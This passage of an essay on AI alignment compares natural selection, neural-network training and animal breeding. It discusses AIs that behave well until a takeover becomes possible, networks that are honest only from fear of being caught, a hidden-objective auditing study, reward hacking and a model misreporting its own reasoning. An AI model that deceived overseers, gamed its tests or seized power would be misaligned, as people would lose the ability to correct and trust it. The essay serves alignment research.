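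The argument for impossibility is weaker than it looks, because an agent can be able to do harm without being inclined to. Most adults could poison a colleague's coffee and never consider it. Minai is right that developers can't make a capable agent safe by removing every dangerous ability, but it doesn't follow that the agent must sometimes use those abilities to do harm.

Bounded alignment makes sense as a standard for the waiter, but it is less suitable for a system that makes a million decisions a day. If people find 99.99% of those decisions acceptable, the system still makes a hundred unacceptable ones daily, and the definition doesn't limit how bad they can be. A rude reply and an engineered plague each count as one lapse. People tolerate the occasional bad dog because it can bite only one person at a time. Minai acknowledges that an AI could out-think people, keep learning for longer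 than a human lifetime and lose its original good behaviour along the way. A standard for such an agent needs to limit its worst behaviour as well as assess its typical behaviour.

### Why evolution's success says little about difficulty

Cannell also takes evolution's success as a sign that alignment isn't terribly hard. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined a similar argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should soon be able to do the same.

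Shulman and Bostrom replied that we would see evolution's success however unlikely it had been. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who evolved the ability to wonder about the odds would live on one of those planets. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions an observer needs to exist guarantee part of what the observer sees.

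Shulman and Bostrom's reasoning seems to apply to kindness, though they don't discuss it. Creatures that couldn't cooperate would never have developed the science and writing that people need to debate AI. A species whose intelligence had driven it to extinction would have no members left to observe the outcome. So humans were bound to find that their ancestors had cooperated well enough and their species had survived so far, whether this is the normal result of evolving intelligence or a rare one.

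How much this weakens Cannell's inference depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

One approach, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone God created. After heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. After tails, the chance was only 1%. The probability of heads is therefore

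0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101.

The other approach adds the self-indication assumption, which says that your existence is evidence for a world with many observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you look at your room number, you should consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning your room number then cancels this out, and the probability of heads is one half.

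The self-indication assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. If we thought easy and hard evolution equally likely beforehand, we should now think easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard. That would help Cannell's argument if the same reasoning applied to kindness. But Shulman and Bostrom note that hardly any evidence from biology could then change our minds, which many people will find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer from our own evolution whether intelligence evolves easily, so we need other evidence.

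Other animals provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Observers have to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they don't have to find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are also clever. These cases make it less likely that memory and tool use are extraordinarily hard to evolve. But the further step to human-level intelligence may still be hard, and all these animals may have inherited some lucky feature, such as nerve cells, from the same ancestor.

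This is a problem for Cannell, who stresses that the brain systems behind empathy are ancient and that mammals have conserved them. If humans and rats inherited these systems from a common ancestor, their empathy counts as one success for evolution, not two. Birds are better evidence, since their line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern reported that African grey parrots passed tokens to a neighbour who could exchange them for food, even when the helper got nothing. If this sort of helpfulness evolved separately in birds, it is probably not a freak accident, though it falls far short of a powerful mind caring about everyone.

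### One failure in a thousand

Suppose that engineers do learn to make good minds, and that each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of producing a bad one. If they make 1,000 minds separately, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Suppose each mind that developers train has a 0.1% chance of being bad. They could train 1,000 minds independently, or train one and copy it 1,000 times. If they copy one mind, there is a 99.9% chance that every copy is good and a 0.1% chance that every copy is bad. Both approaches produce one bad mind on average, but which is riskier depends on how many bad minds it takes to cause a disaster.

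| Bad minds needed for a disaster | 1,000 independent minds | 1,000 copies of one mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

Making one good mind and copying it would be much safer than making minds independently if a single bad one could destroy the world, but independence would be safer if the good minds could restrain a few bad ones. Human societies mostly rely on independence, since one callous person usually has many decent neighbours. Irish farmers lost a similar protection in the 1840s, when they depended heavily on one variety of potato. Potatoes grow from pieces of other potatoes, so the plants were nearly identical, and the same blight could kill them all.

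Real copies of an AI would fall somewhere between the two columns, because they share their flaws but don't all meet the same situations. Suppose every copy behaves badly in one situation in a million, and each of 1,000 copies meets 1,000 situations a day. If the situations are unrelated, there will be about one failure a day, and people can learn from it and fix every copy. If the trigger is a news event that all the copies read about in the same hour, they will all fail at once. The same could happen if the flaw is a willingness to seize power when it becomes possible, since every copy might recognise the same opportunity.

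Screening could reduce the 0.1%, but the calculation would keep the same form. So we can't tell how worried to be from the failure rate alone. We also need to know whether failures occur together and what happens after the first one.

### Whether anyone can recover from the first failure

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there may be no recovering from an alignment failure, so developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. They can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but at some point they will run a system capable of killing everyone, and if its aims are wrong, nobody will survive to correct it. The history of most technologies would then be a misleading guide. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied the wreckage after crashes and people were still alive to build better planes.

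Cannell's answer is to let the failures happen inside simulated worlds, or simboxes, where engineers would score how well agents treat one another and change the design when it goes wrong. His design especially needs this testing because the agents start out selfish and are supposed to become altruistic as they learn. He admits the timing is tricky. If the change comes too early, the agent may not learn enough, and if it comes too late, the agent could become powerful while still selfish. In a simbox, such a mistake would ruin a simulated world, and the engineers would learn from it.

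The agents would know nothing about computers and have no words for a simulation. Cannell worries that an agent that expected a god to judge it after death might behave well for the reward, and the engineers couldn't tell whether it was really kind. He would prefer atheist agents or, failing that, agents whose gods reward something unrelated to kindness.

This ignorance makes the agents easier to contain, but it also makes them weaker. Cannell points out that von Neumann, born in a village around 400 BCE, would at best have become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. An agent that behaves well in those conditions has shown how it behaves without modern science or the internet. Cannell's partial answer is to let some agents acquire enormous powers inside the simulation, with magic in place of technology, and see whether they save their world or destroy it. This is a much better test than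 watching agents with little power, but it is hard to apply to today's leading language models, because companies train them on huge amounts of internet text, including discussions of how people test AI.

Developers could instead increase a system's power in small steps and stop when something goes wrong. A system that is only slightly more capable than the one before will often behave in nearly the same way, but a small increase in ability can make a completely new action possible. Many of the Swiss leaders behaved differently once they had the very selfish option, though they were the same people as before. An AI that would take over if it could might behave perfectly at every step until a takeover became possible.

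Yudkowsky's argument depends on that step being irreversible. If many systems of similar ability watched one another, or if people kept control of the hardware, the first attempt at a takeover might fail and serve as a warning. Cannell expects the first AGIs to be about as capable as humans, which would give people a reasonable chance of stopping one. He would let an agent out of its simulation only if the likely benefits justified the risk. Once the agent is out, people can correct a mistake only if they notice it while they can still switch the agent off.

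## How evolution, neural-network training and deliberate design differ

Cannell's last reply to the objector is that engineers are "not using some blind genetic evolutionary process". That is true of bridge designers, but AI companies combine deliberate design with an automatic search. People choose the network's architecture, the data and the scoring, and gradient descent sets the weights.

| | Natural selection | Training a network | Deliberate design |
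|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome | Weights, often many billions | A plan |
| How credit reaches the parts | Whole organisms reproduce or don't | A calculation gives a slope for each weight | The designer reasons about parts and tests them |
| Foresight | None | None beyond the next small step | As good as the designer's theory |
| Wait for feedback | A generation | Usually seconds | Minutes to years |
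| Target | Shifts with rivals and surroundings | Fixed until developers change it | Whatever the designer writes down |
| Inspecting and reusing parts | No inspection; offspring inherit genes | Exact copying, partial understanding | Routine |
| Supervision while the mind learns | None | Possible at every step | Up to the designer |

The largest technical difference between evolution and neural-network training is how they separate the effects of individual changes. If a child has one new mutation that improves memory and another that weakens the heart, selection acts on both together. It can separate them only over many generations, as sexual reproduction puts each mutation into different bodies. Gradient descent calculates at every step how a small change to each of a network's parameters, of which there may be billions, would affect its error.

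Suppose someone changes all *n* weights of a network slightly and at random. Typically only about 1/√*n* of the step's length lies along the direction of fastest improvement, and half the time it points the wrong way. For a billion weights, that is one part in about 32,000. Averaging *N* random trials, each weighted by its score, raises the useful fraction to roughly

√(*N* / (*N* + *n*)).

It would take a billion trials to bring this to 0.71. Gradient descent gets the direction from one pass through the network and back.

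Neither evolution nor gradient descent plans ahead. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. Evolution could not rebuild the human eye from scratch, because every intermediate animal had to see. Gradient descent also only adjusts an existing network, but engineers can discard that network and train one with a different architecture.

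The human lineage has gone through very roughly 250,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 went through about 100,000 training updates in a matter of weeks.

### How little of a brain fits in a genome

Gradient descent adjusts the connections of the finished network directly. Selection can change only the genome, and Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, worked out how little of a brain a genome could describe. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells and 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording where one synapse leads means picking out one cell among 10¹¹, which takes

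log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.

A complete list of the brain's wiring would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if it encoded nothing else. Even with the one bit per synapse that *Lost in translation* assumes, the genome is about 17,000 times too small.

The genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has ample room to list all of its 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Larger animals have too many connections to list, so their genomes need to encode rules instead. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. More complicated rules can produce elaborate behaviour. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. A mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

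In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested how much ability a short description can encode. They used a large network with 636,010 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits, and much smaller "genomic" networks to generate the large one. A genomic network took the labels of two artificial nerve cells and gave the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network a little, fitted the genomic networks to the result, rebuilt the large network from them, and repeated this 500 times. With 1,973 numbers in the genomic networks, the rebuilt network recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for a network trained in the usual way. With 613 numbers, it still recognised 79%, when guessing would give 10%.

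Compression also seemed to discourage odd ways of moving in a test that rewarded a simulated cheetah for going forward. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which could earn about as much as running. With a brain set up by a genomic network about a fifth its size, the cheetah ran normally, and it adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. Shuvaev and colleagues think the narrow genome discourages tricks that work only in one environment.

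The cheetah result comes from a single task, and the benefit did not appear in every test. A network that had been through the bottleneck for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. The experiment also had advantages that evolution lacks, since it used gradient descent throughout and let the genome copy what the network had learned. It shows how far a useful network can be compressed, but gives little evidence about how natural selection would find the compressed version.

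If the genome's limited capacity does filter out odd strategies more generally, this counts against optimists about AI alignment. A genome has little room for highly specific quirks of motive, but training directly adjusts billions of weights, which have room for any quirk that happens to raise the score.

### Why genes cannot write a goal into an adult brain

Even a much larger genome would have trouble making people want descendants. The genome is fixed at conception, but a person's idea of a descendant forms over years of learning, in nerve cells that nobody could have identified in advance. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that genes therefore can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death, or of cheating on a partner, and attaches fear or pleasure to them. They can, however, attach a reward to signals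 from the eye, because the cells of the retina are always in the same place.

Turner's best evidence is that people blind from birth care about others like everyone else. Large areas of their brains serve different purposes than in sighted people, so their concept of a person probably forms in a different place. If people cared about each other because an innate circuit detected that concept at a fixed location, the circuit would fail in people born blind. Turner sees only about a 3% chance that genes have direct access to several interesting thoughts of this kind.

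*The heritability of human values* objects to Turner's argument by citing behaviour genetics, which finds that genes influence what people value. That finding is compatible with most of the argument. A gene that made company slightly more pleasant could lead more of its carriers to put family first, without containing any description of a family. Comments on Turner's essay also describe ways around the obstacle he raises. Genes can use signals from the body, such as hunger, or an innate detector that needs to work only briefly. For example, a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother, and then learns what she looks like.

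In all these cases, the genes rely on a proxy that is available before the concept forms. Selection could not make humans care about genetic fitness itself, because no ancestral human had the concept and so none could care about it more than others did.

Developers of language models are in a better position than evolution was. Their models learn from text in which people discuss promises, consent and each other's welfare, so the models have already learned these concepts while developers are still adjusting the models' behaviour. Like the genome, developers can't build in concern for human welfare before training, because nobody knows yet which weights will represent it. But developers can look for the concept afterwards and then train the model further.

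### Which part of AI development resembles evolution

Byrnes gave the evolution analogy a precise form in order to reject it. As *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* defines it, the analogy makes three claims about how AGI will come about:

1. People will run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm will do most of the real design work, and people will look at the result without knowing how it works.
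3. The inner algorithm will be the AGI on its own. It will answer questions without the outer one running, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

Byrnes thinks any two of these could be true together, but not all three. An automatic search might only tune a few settings, such as the number of layers, in a learning method that people wrote and understand. Or the system might have to keep learning in order to think, as Byrnes believes people do. Someone who notices that two of their beliefs conflict can work out a better view and build on it minutes later, whereas GPT-3's weights don't change during use.

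Byrnes bases his prediction partly on how engineers have copied nature before. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they designed their aeroplane themselves instead of imitating evolution. Byrnes also argues that automatic search suits programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write. A program that recognises trucks, for example, has to capture many details of shape and colour but can run thousands of times a second. Running a learning method once, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the method relies on a few general principles that people can understand. He therefore argues that engineers should write the learning method themselves, which is why he compares their code with the genome.

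Large language models fit the evolution analogy better than Byrnes expected AGI to. Engineers wrote their learning method, as he predicted, but the trained models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, an ability that gradient descent produced and no engineer wrote. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 learned in a sense, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. In 2026 the most capable systems are still large trained networks, and they usually handle long tasks by taking notes and rereading them, without any change to their weights. Whether this will be enough for AGI is unsettled, but Byrnes's argument doesn't justify dismissing the evolution analogy for the systems in use today.

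### Pope's argument about learning within a lifetime

Even if training had the same two-level structure as evolution, it could behave very differently, depending on how much of the learning happens at each level. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses this difference in how learning is divided to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. That sudden growth is the precedent for the "sharp left turn" that Soares fears.

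In most species, Pope says, each generation learns a great deal and then dies, and its knowledge dies with it. Only the genome carries over, slightly changed. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years. That comes to

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while selection makes one. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. If only one part in 10,000 did, culture would still accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes. These inputs are guesses, but even if the result is a hundred times too high, culture wins easily.

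AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so Pope sees no similar store of wasted learning that an AI could start using. He says that to repeat what happened to humans, developers would have to build a learner whose training target doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much compute as the process that shapes it, and let it run unsupervised. Natural selection shaped humans in this way. It has no way to intervene when a teenager decides to become a monk, whereas developers can check a model during training and stop.

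Pope also denies that contraception shows how a trained mind behaves in a new environment. Modern people learned in the modern world from birth, rather than growing up on the savannah and then moving to cities. In his view, they are a second training run on different data, so it is no surprise that they turned out differently from their ancestors.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's conditions are much stricter than the danger requires. Developers could create such a learner by accident, and it wouldn't need a billionfold advantage, only one large enough to outdo the process meant to control it. Supervision can also exist without being effective. For example, reproduction limits culture somewhat, since religious orders that forbid children have to keep recruiting, but this hasn't made people care about genetic fitness.

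Mowshowitz accepts for the sake of argument that modern people are a separate training run, but he isn't reassured. He argues that if a mind's values depend heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep changing their data and methods should expect the values to change too. This seems right to me as a reply to Pope's optimism, but it doesn't refute Pope's correction of the contraception example.

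Mowshowitz also points out that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously worked to spread their genes, everyone would have found this reassuring about AI. What actually happened should therefore count as evidence too. Pope's answer, in a comment on the reply, uses Bayes' rule. Let *G* be the idea that some general tendency makes learners leap ahead of whatever process made them, and let *J* be the human jump. Then

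P(*G* | *J*) / P(not *G* | *J*) = P(*G*) / P(not *G*) × P(*J* | *G*) / P(*J* | not *G*).

Pope thinks culture made the jump practically certain with or without *G*. If so, the last fraction is 1, and the jump is not evidence for or against *G*. If the jump was still practically certain with *G* but had only a 50% chance without it, the fact that it happened would double the odds of *G*.

So a lot depends on how sure we are that passing on knowledge explains the jump. Other critics doubt Pope's account of the biology. Many animals teach their young or let them learn by imitation, and beavers leave dams behind. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that so much of the benefit went unused for so long when some of the means already existed. Fire or large-scale cooperation may have mattered as much, or culture may have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas competed.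 A dam carries far less information than a language, though. Pope's explanation is plausible, but not certain enough for us to set the fraction at exactly 1.

Pope's point about supervision is more useful for judging faulty minds, but it depends on developers continuing to supervise. He says AI progress could still speed up sharply if AI systems do AI research or choose their own training data. He considers the second riskier, because repeated rounds of choosing data could carry a system away from human values. Both would also give people more to check in less time.

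### When a designer can do better than evolution

Improving on evolution's successes is a different task from avoiding its failures. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest testing proposals to enhance human beings by asking why, if the change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good answer, all of which apply to artificial minds.

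An old compromise may no longer make sense if conditions have changed. The human brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of their energy, and around 60% in newborns. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal. A data centre doesn't have this size limit and can buy more electricity, so its owners can avoid some of the compromises that limited human brains.

People may also want something that selection never favoured. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could easily turn one into a device for collecting rainwater. Someone who gave all their food to strangers would have left few descendants, however good their brain, so the rarity of such people is poor evidence that unlimited kindness is hard to build. This supports Cannell's optimism better than evolution's blindness does, because even a perfect search for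 fitness would have produced limited kindness.

Finally, designers may have tools that evolution lacked. AI developers can save a copy of a network, change one thing and compare the two versions, or go back to an earlier one. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution in claiming this advantage, since evolution has often achieved with primitive means what the best technology can't.

Small changes pass their test more easily than new designs, since the technician starts with a working car. They also cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, even though doctors were only trying to repair bodies that had worked before. Sleep has functions besides saving energy that scientists understand poorly, so drugs that let well-fed people do without it may be unsafe. Cannell's plan to leave out most human emotions, including fear, carries the same risk.

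### How blind gradient descent is

Pope stresses that gradient descent gives developers better control over a network than a blind search would, even if they don't know how the network works inside. But that control is over the network's loss, which is its score on the training examples. Suppose one network gives honest answers because it values honesty, and another because it expects to be caught lying. If they give the same answers to every training example, they have the same loss despite their different reasons.

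Selection has the same limitation. If one father feeds his children out of love and another does it to impress the neighbours, and the children thrive equally, selection does not favour the loving father. Training may still make one kind of network more likely than the other, perhaps because it is simpler, but developers can't choose which, whereas a designer who understood the mechanism could. Present practice is therefore closer to evolution than Cannell's reply suggests on the question that matters most for alignment.

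Whether the search uses slopes also matters less than one might expect. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to all the weights, scores each altered copy and moves the model towards the changes that did well. They used only 30 altered copies per step on models with up to 8 billion weights. By the formula above, less than one part in 10,000 of each step should point in the best direction. Yet the method beat standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle and gave more consistent results from run to run. When the task was to answer concisely, the models it trained were also less prone to earn reward with short nonsense. This is probably because a trained model already has most of the skills it needs, so many different small changes will improve it.

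*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) speeds up the method with a simpler kind of random change, reporting a hundredfold increase for large populations of big models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained this way lost more of their earlier abilities than models trained by reinforcement learning. We would expect this from the formula, since most of each step goes in directions unrelated to the task.

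Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps selection but makes variation much less blind. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores them, and the best programs become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969.

Qiu and colleagues' results show that random variation need not produce worse behaviour when people choose how models are scored and monitor the outcome. They don't show that anyone could evolve a leading language model from scratch, because the experiments started from models that gradient descent had already trained. Cannell's reply is stronger if it relies more on human supervision than on how sophisticated the search is.

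Supervision would be much more effective if people could see why a network does what it does. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the network's internal activity. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Genes cannot single out a learned concept in an adult brain and strengthen it in this way.

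In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first represented Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found that the model added numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

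Such tools can help people find a bad aim. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, and searching the training data helped the successful teams a lot.

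In 2026 developers still can't read a large model's aims from its weights as an engineer reads a plan, and repairing a model is harder than finding a faulty part and removing it. Pope mentions a study of a small language model in which some components copied a person's name to the right place in a sentence. When the researchers disabled those components, others that normally did something else took over the copying.

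## Breeding and testing: keeping only the best candidates

Developers who can't repair a faulty model can discard it and keep a better one. Cannell uses this idea in an online discussion of the argument from evolution. The future of a species depends on the few who leave the most descendants, so he thinks we should judge evolution by people like Genghis Khan and modern sperm donors. Developers who use a similar search will also scale up only their best samples, so only the alignment of those samples matters.

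Cannell is right that the rejects hardly matter, provided they do no harm during the tests. But Genghis Khan counts as one of evolution's best samples because of the descendants he actually had, whereas a developer has to choose a system before release, using test results to guess how it will behave once it has real power.

A good test result is also partly luck. Suppose developers train 100 candidates and copy the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between score and actual quality is 0.5, the winner's quality will on average be about 1.25 standard deviations above average. Training 1,000 candidates would raise that to 1.6, while keeping the original 100 and improving the test until the correlation was 0.8 would raise it to 2.0.

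### Christiano's breeding argument

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, makes a more careful argument for selection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for training because people can shape training deliberately, and suggests animal breeding instead.

Christiano thinks that if people bred other people for friendliness and "corrigibility", meaning willingness to accept correction, the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly people always ran the breeding, he thinks the process would plausibly break down only very far beyond that range.

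The argument depends on the judges improving along with the candidates, which keeps the gap in ability between them small. Breeders whose ability stayed fixed would eventually face offspring clever enough to fool them. One weakness of this arrangement is that an unfriendly person who became a judge could favour other unfriendly people.

Christiano gives little support for this view and calls the conclusion tentative. In the same essay, he says that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. So he is arguing against confident pessimism, and he isn't claiming that alignment will be easy.

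Yudkowsky called the essay a solid contribution, but neither he nor Soares seems to have published an answer to the point about breeding. A member of MIRI's staff has offered a personal answer, using tigers as an example. Deer can't tell orange from green, so selection by deer never removed the tiger's orange colour, even though tigers hide in green undergrowth. An AI system could likewise vary freely in any respect that its developers' tests don't measure. Another commenter replied that the tiger is very well camouflaged from the animals it hunts, so selection did achieve what it selected for. Both are right, but the colour became a serious problem when tigers met people with rifles, who can tell orange from green.

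*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* answers the breeding argument more directly. People might learn to game whatever measure of friendliness the breeders used. Also, friendly people already exist, so breeders would only have to make them more common, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from.

### Foxes selected for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, the experimenters bred only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females, choosing foxes that responded warmly to them, for example by whining and wagging their tails. They sometimes brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.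 They did not train the foxes, because they wanted to select for inherited tameness.

Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that 18% of pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation. After forty years, the figure was 70 to 80%.

Breeders predict such changes with a simple formula,

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents are above the population average, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring reliably inherit, and *R* is the expected improvement in the next generation. Trut attributed about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to genes. If we use that as a rough value for *h*², parents who score 2 points above average should have pups who score about 0.7 above it. A copied network inherits everything from the original, but any part of the original's test score that was due to luck still won't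 carry over.

Blood tests suggest that foxes bred for tame behaviour feel less fear as well as showing less. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations. The tame foxes had less cortisol, a stress hormone, both before and after someone caught and restrained them, and their body temperature rose less. Breeders had selected the line by its behaviour, so the hormone levels were a separate check on whether the foxes were really calmer. The groups were small, with 12 to 19 tame foxes and 9 or 10 ordinary ones.

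The experiment is weaker evidence that selection can create tameness from nothing. *Human Social Evolution* notes that people had bred the founding foxes in captivity for about 50 years before Belyaev began, and *Being a Dog* describes them as Canadian farm stock already selected for docility. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' history to fur farms in eastern Canada and argued that some changes usually credited to Belyaev's selection, such as white patches in the coat, were present before it started.

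The main result holds despite this criticism, since the selected foxes did become much tamer than other farm foxes. But the criticism does support the objection that breeders need existing variation to select from. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* concludes from the fast response in the first ten generations that selection was probably acting on genetic variation the founders already had.

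Developers of language models also start with useful variation, because their models learn from the writing of many honest and kind people. But they eventually want those qualities in a system far more capable than any of the writers, and they have no examples of such a system to select.

### Hens selected by the cage

Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death. A breeder who keeps the best individual layers may be keeping bullies that do well by harming their neighbours. In 1996 William Muir reported an experiment in which he selected whole families instead. He housed the daughters of each cock together in cages of nine, with their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family according to how the group did.

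According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% within a few more generations. That was close to the mortality of unselected hens kept alone, where no other hen could peck them. Muir also reported that yearly egg production per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237, mostly because more hens survived.

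*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains the difference by separating a gene's direct effect on its owner from its "associative" effect on the owner's cage-mates. Suppose a tendency to bully adds 10 eggs a year to a hen's own total but costs each of her eight cage-mates 5. The effect on the cage is

10 − (8 × 5) = −30 eggs.

A breeder will keep a bullying hen when comparing individual birds, but reject her family when comparing cages. Plants can show the same pattern. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes an experiment on *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, in which leaf area responded to selection among groups but not among individuals.

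Muir stopped most of the deaths by changing what he selected for, without needing to know which genes caused the pecking. AI developers could make the same mistake as a breeder who selects hens by their individual egg counts, for instance by keeping whichever trading agent earns the most without checking what happens to its partners. Testing agents in groups and scoring how well everyone does would avoid this mistake. Muir could easily count deaths and eggs, but harm to a business partner can be hard to see and may take years to appear.

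### What else changes when people breed for temperament

Dogs have lived with people for well over ten thousand years. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) presents them as a somewhat reassuring example. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

Selection for temperament may change other traits. *Human Social Evolution* lists shorter legs and snouts, floppy ears, curly tails and mating outside the usual season among the changes in the Siberian foxes. Biologists call these changes the domestication syndrome, and they disagree about how real it is. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that the skulls of tame foxes and unselected farm foxes barely differed, though both differed from those of wild foxes. Selection for tameness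 therefore can't explain most of the difference between the skulls of tame and wild foxes.

*The taming of the neural crest* reports that most domesticated mammals have only some of the expected traits. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the traits to changes in how the animals reproduce. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that coat colour did not predict cortisol levels, so a breeder couldn't identify the calm dogs by their coats.

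A change in how dogs solve problems may be more relevant to AI. In 2015 Monique Udell gave dogs and wolves two minutes to open a puzzle box with food inside. The wolves succeeded about 80% of the time and the dogs about 5%, whether or not a person was present. Upbringing may explain part of the gap, since pet dogs get their meals from people and learn to leave things alone. But people who favour obedient animals may also be selecting for a tendency to give up and wait for help. Developers who select for deference could get a less capable system, and would then face commercial pressure to relax the selection.

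Even a very affectionate dog wants something narrower than human welfare. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* imagines superintelligent dogs replacing people with ideal owners, who would love the dogs and play with them more than any human could. Today's dogs can't do this, so breeders have never had a chance to select against it. The post suggests that people actually breeding dogs for intelligence would have time to breed for better aims too, checking at each stage. This is close to Christiano's second scenario, and both depend on how good the checks are.

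### Guided selection and selfish machines

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish. In his view, AI already meets the three conditions for natural selection, because companies build different systems, drop the unsuccessful ones and base new versions on those that did well.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI can meet these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. Blind selection favors traits that help their carriers get copied, as self-preservation and a drive to acquire resources usually do, while guided selection favors the traits that the person in charge wants. Dogs meet all three conditions just as wolves do, but a dog that attacks people is likely to have fewer puppies because its owners won't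 breed from it.

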